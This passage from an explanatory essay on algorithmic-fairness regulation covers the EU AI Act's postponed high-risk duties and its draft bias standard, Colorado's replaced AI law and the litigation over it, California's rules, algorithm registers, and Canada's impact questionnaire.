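The July changes also postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company with a flawed hiring tool therefore has a reason to sell it before the deadline and then leave it alone, which is the wrong incentive if a better target or more data would fix the flaw.

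### Leaving the meaning of bias to standards

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, summarises these biases as those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. That description does not specify whether to compare false positive rates or false discovery rates, or how big a difference is too big.

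Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. Companies don't have to follow them, but if a company follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, regulators will presume that it complies with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The standard for bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October 2026.

As Napolitano describes it, the draft accepts that a system can't do its best on every measure of bias at once. It requires the maker to:

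- identify the groups at risk, starting from the list of protected traits in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights;
- choose a measure for each risk and justify it;
- fix the largest acceptable error before testing;
- record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documents.

Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring someone to state which disparity they accept and why. Suppose the maker of the invented welfare tool chose the false discovery rate and allowed a gap of five points. The tool would pass because that rate is 40% in both groups, even though it wrongly flags 40% of blameless people in A and 10% in B. But the maker would have to explain in writing why that measure is appropriate when the risk is needless investigation, and would struggle to do so. Local Law 144 does not require such an explanation.

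The draft also requires the maker to prove that a system is acceptable. This should matter most for small groups. If a tool wrongly flags exactly 10% of the 50 blameless people tested from each of two groups, the true rates could still differ by about 12 points, so the test can't show that the gap is within five points. With 800 people from each group, the uncertainty shrinks to about three points, and the tool could pass.

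The draft also has weaknesses. Makers have to test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing what happens to people in practice. If an agency buys a tool and lowers its threshold, the error rates will change, perhaps by more than the maker's tolerance, and the bias profile won't show it. Makers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so these systems don't need an outside audit. The bias profile goes to the authorities, not the public, so the people affected have no right to know which measure the maker chose.

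Many critics argue that deciding which errors matter is politics and that private bodies shouldn't do it. CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the standards, are associations of national standards organisations with unelected committees. *Standardised bias?* raises doubts about their legitimacy and about whether standards can handle fundamental rights at all. Participation is wider than the committees, since any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out. Still, a trade union can find someone to read a technical draft far more easily than a welfare claimant can.

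A better defence of standards is that the right measure depends on the context. Equal selection rates would send the wrong people for diabetes screening, as explained earlier, but might make sense for a university whose applicants went to very unequal schools. A law that fixed one measure and one tolerance for every use would cause harm in some of them. The committees apparently agree. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the related draft on risk management requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

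That defence answers the complaint about committees by leaving the political choice to companies. It is a good argument for letting the measure vary, but not for keeping the justification private. If makers had to publish their bias profiles, a campaigner could dispute the measure chosen for a particular tool, and no committee would have to pick one measure for every tool.

European data protection law restricts the use of data on traits such as ethnicity, which makes it harder to test systems for bias. Until July 2026, the AI Act made an exception only for the makers of high-risk systems. The exception now also covers the organisations that use those systems and the makers and users of other systems, as long as they can't find or correct the bias without such data. A city now has a clearer right to check whether its tool wrongly flags more people from one ethnic group, but Orrick notes that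 the change creates no duty to check.

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI law required the makers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and it required impact assessments every year. A duty of care works more like negligence law than a numerical limit on disparities. An organisation that had never calculated its tool's error rates might therefore have had to explain why a careful organisation wouldn't have calculated them either.

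Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's AI law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed the law and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators couldn't agree on a revision in 2025, so they postponed the law to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and a magistrate judge suspended its enforcement on 27 April. According to Enterprise DNA, the US Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law conflicted with federal authority and the Constitution. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws more generally.

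On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing Colorado's AI Act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado's new law covers more tools than New York's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it applies whenever a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about things like jobs, loans, housing or public benefits, and affects the result. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only when software largely replaces human judgement. A Californian company can avoid them by having each case reviewed by someone who understands the output and has the power to change the decision,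 but this wouldn't be enough to avoid Colorado's law.

A person who loses out will get a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it, and can ask how to correct factual errors in her data, but she can't correct a score or a prediction. If a lender's tool wrongly rejects a woman who would have repaid, and every fact on her file is accurate, she has nothing to correct. She may be able to get a person to look again, since the state's draft rules deal with human review, but the law doesn't require the account she receives to mention that the tool wrongly rejects four times as many people in her group as in another.

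Colorado's replacement AI law bars makers and users of these systems from shifting liability for discrimination to each other by contract, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. A vendor could still argue, as Workday does, that it didn't make the decisions, but it couldn't use a clause in its customers' contracts to shift liability to them.

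Consequences for breaking the law may be delayed. The attorney general published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The suspension of enforcement also covers the new law. According to LawFuel, xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask the court to block the law, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides. If the state finished on 15 December, xAI could wait until 12 January to file, and by then the law would be in effect but nobody could enforce it. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in early October.

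The attorney general has also said he will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". This helps companies that are still learning the rules, but most of the disparities in this field are unintentional. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise isn't binding and leaves those words undefined. The Chamber wants at least a year's delay after the final rules appear. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations have instead asked for stronger rules.

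### Registers and panels

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use, so people can at least find out that a system exists. New York City has published such a list every year under another local law, and its March 2026 edition listed a record number of tools. However, a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The record could mean that agencies were using more tools, or just that they had become better at reporting them.

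A detailed entry can also leave out the trade-off. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the kinds of data the model used, the staff who checked its advice and several risk assessments, though it links to only one of them. It gives no error rate for any group and doesn't mention that the city had chosen to equalise the false positive share. An applicant could learn that the model used data on her assets, but not which disparity the city had decided to accept. The register also seems unlikely to have affected the outcome, since the city stopped the project because of its own test results.

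Some people hope that deliberative panels could supply the missing reasons. These panels bring together a small group of residents, often picked by lot, to hear evidence and recommend a policy. A panel could compare several versions of a tool and say which disparities it would accept, and an agency that disagreed would have to explain why. But none of the rules described here requires a panel, so they provide no evidence about whether one would change an agency's choice of measure or tolerance.

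Canada's questionnaire asks departments whom they consulted and whether those people raised concerns. The answers are worth 10 of the 75 points for reducing risk, and a department needs 60 to qualify for the 15% deduction. A department that consulted nobody could still score 65 on the other questions and get the full deduction.
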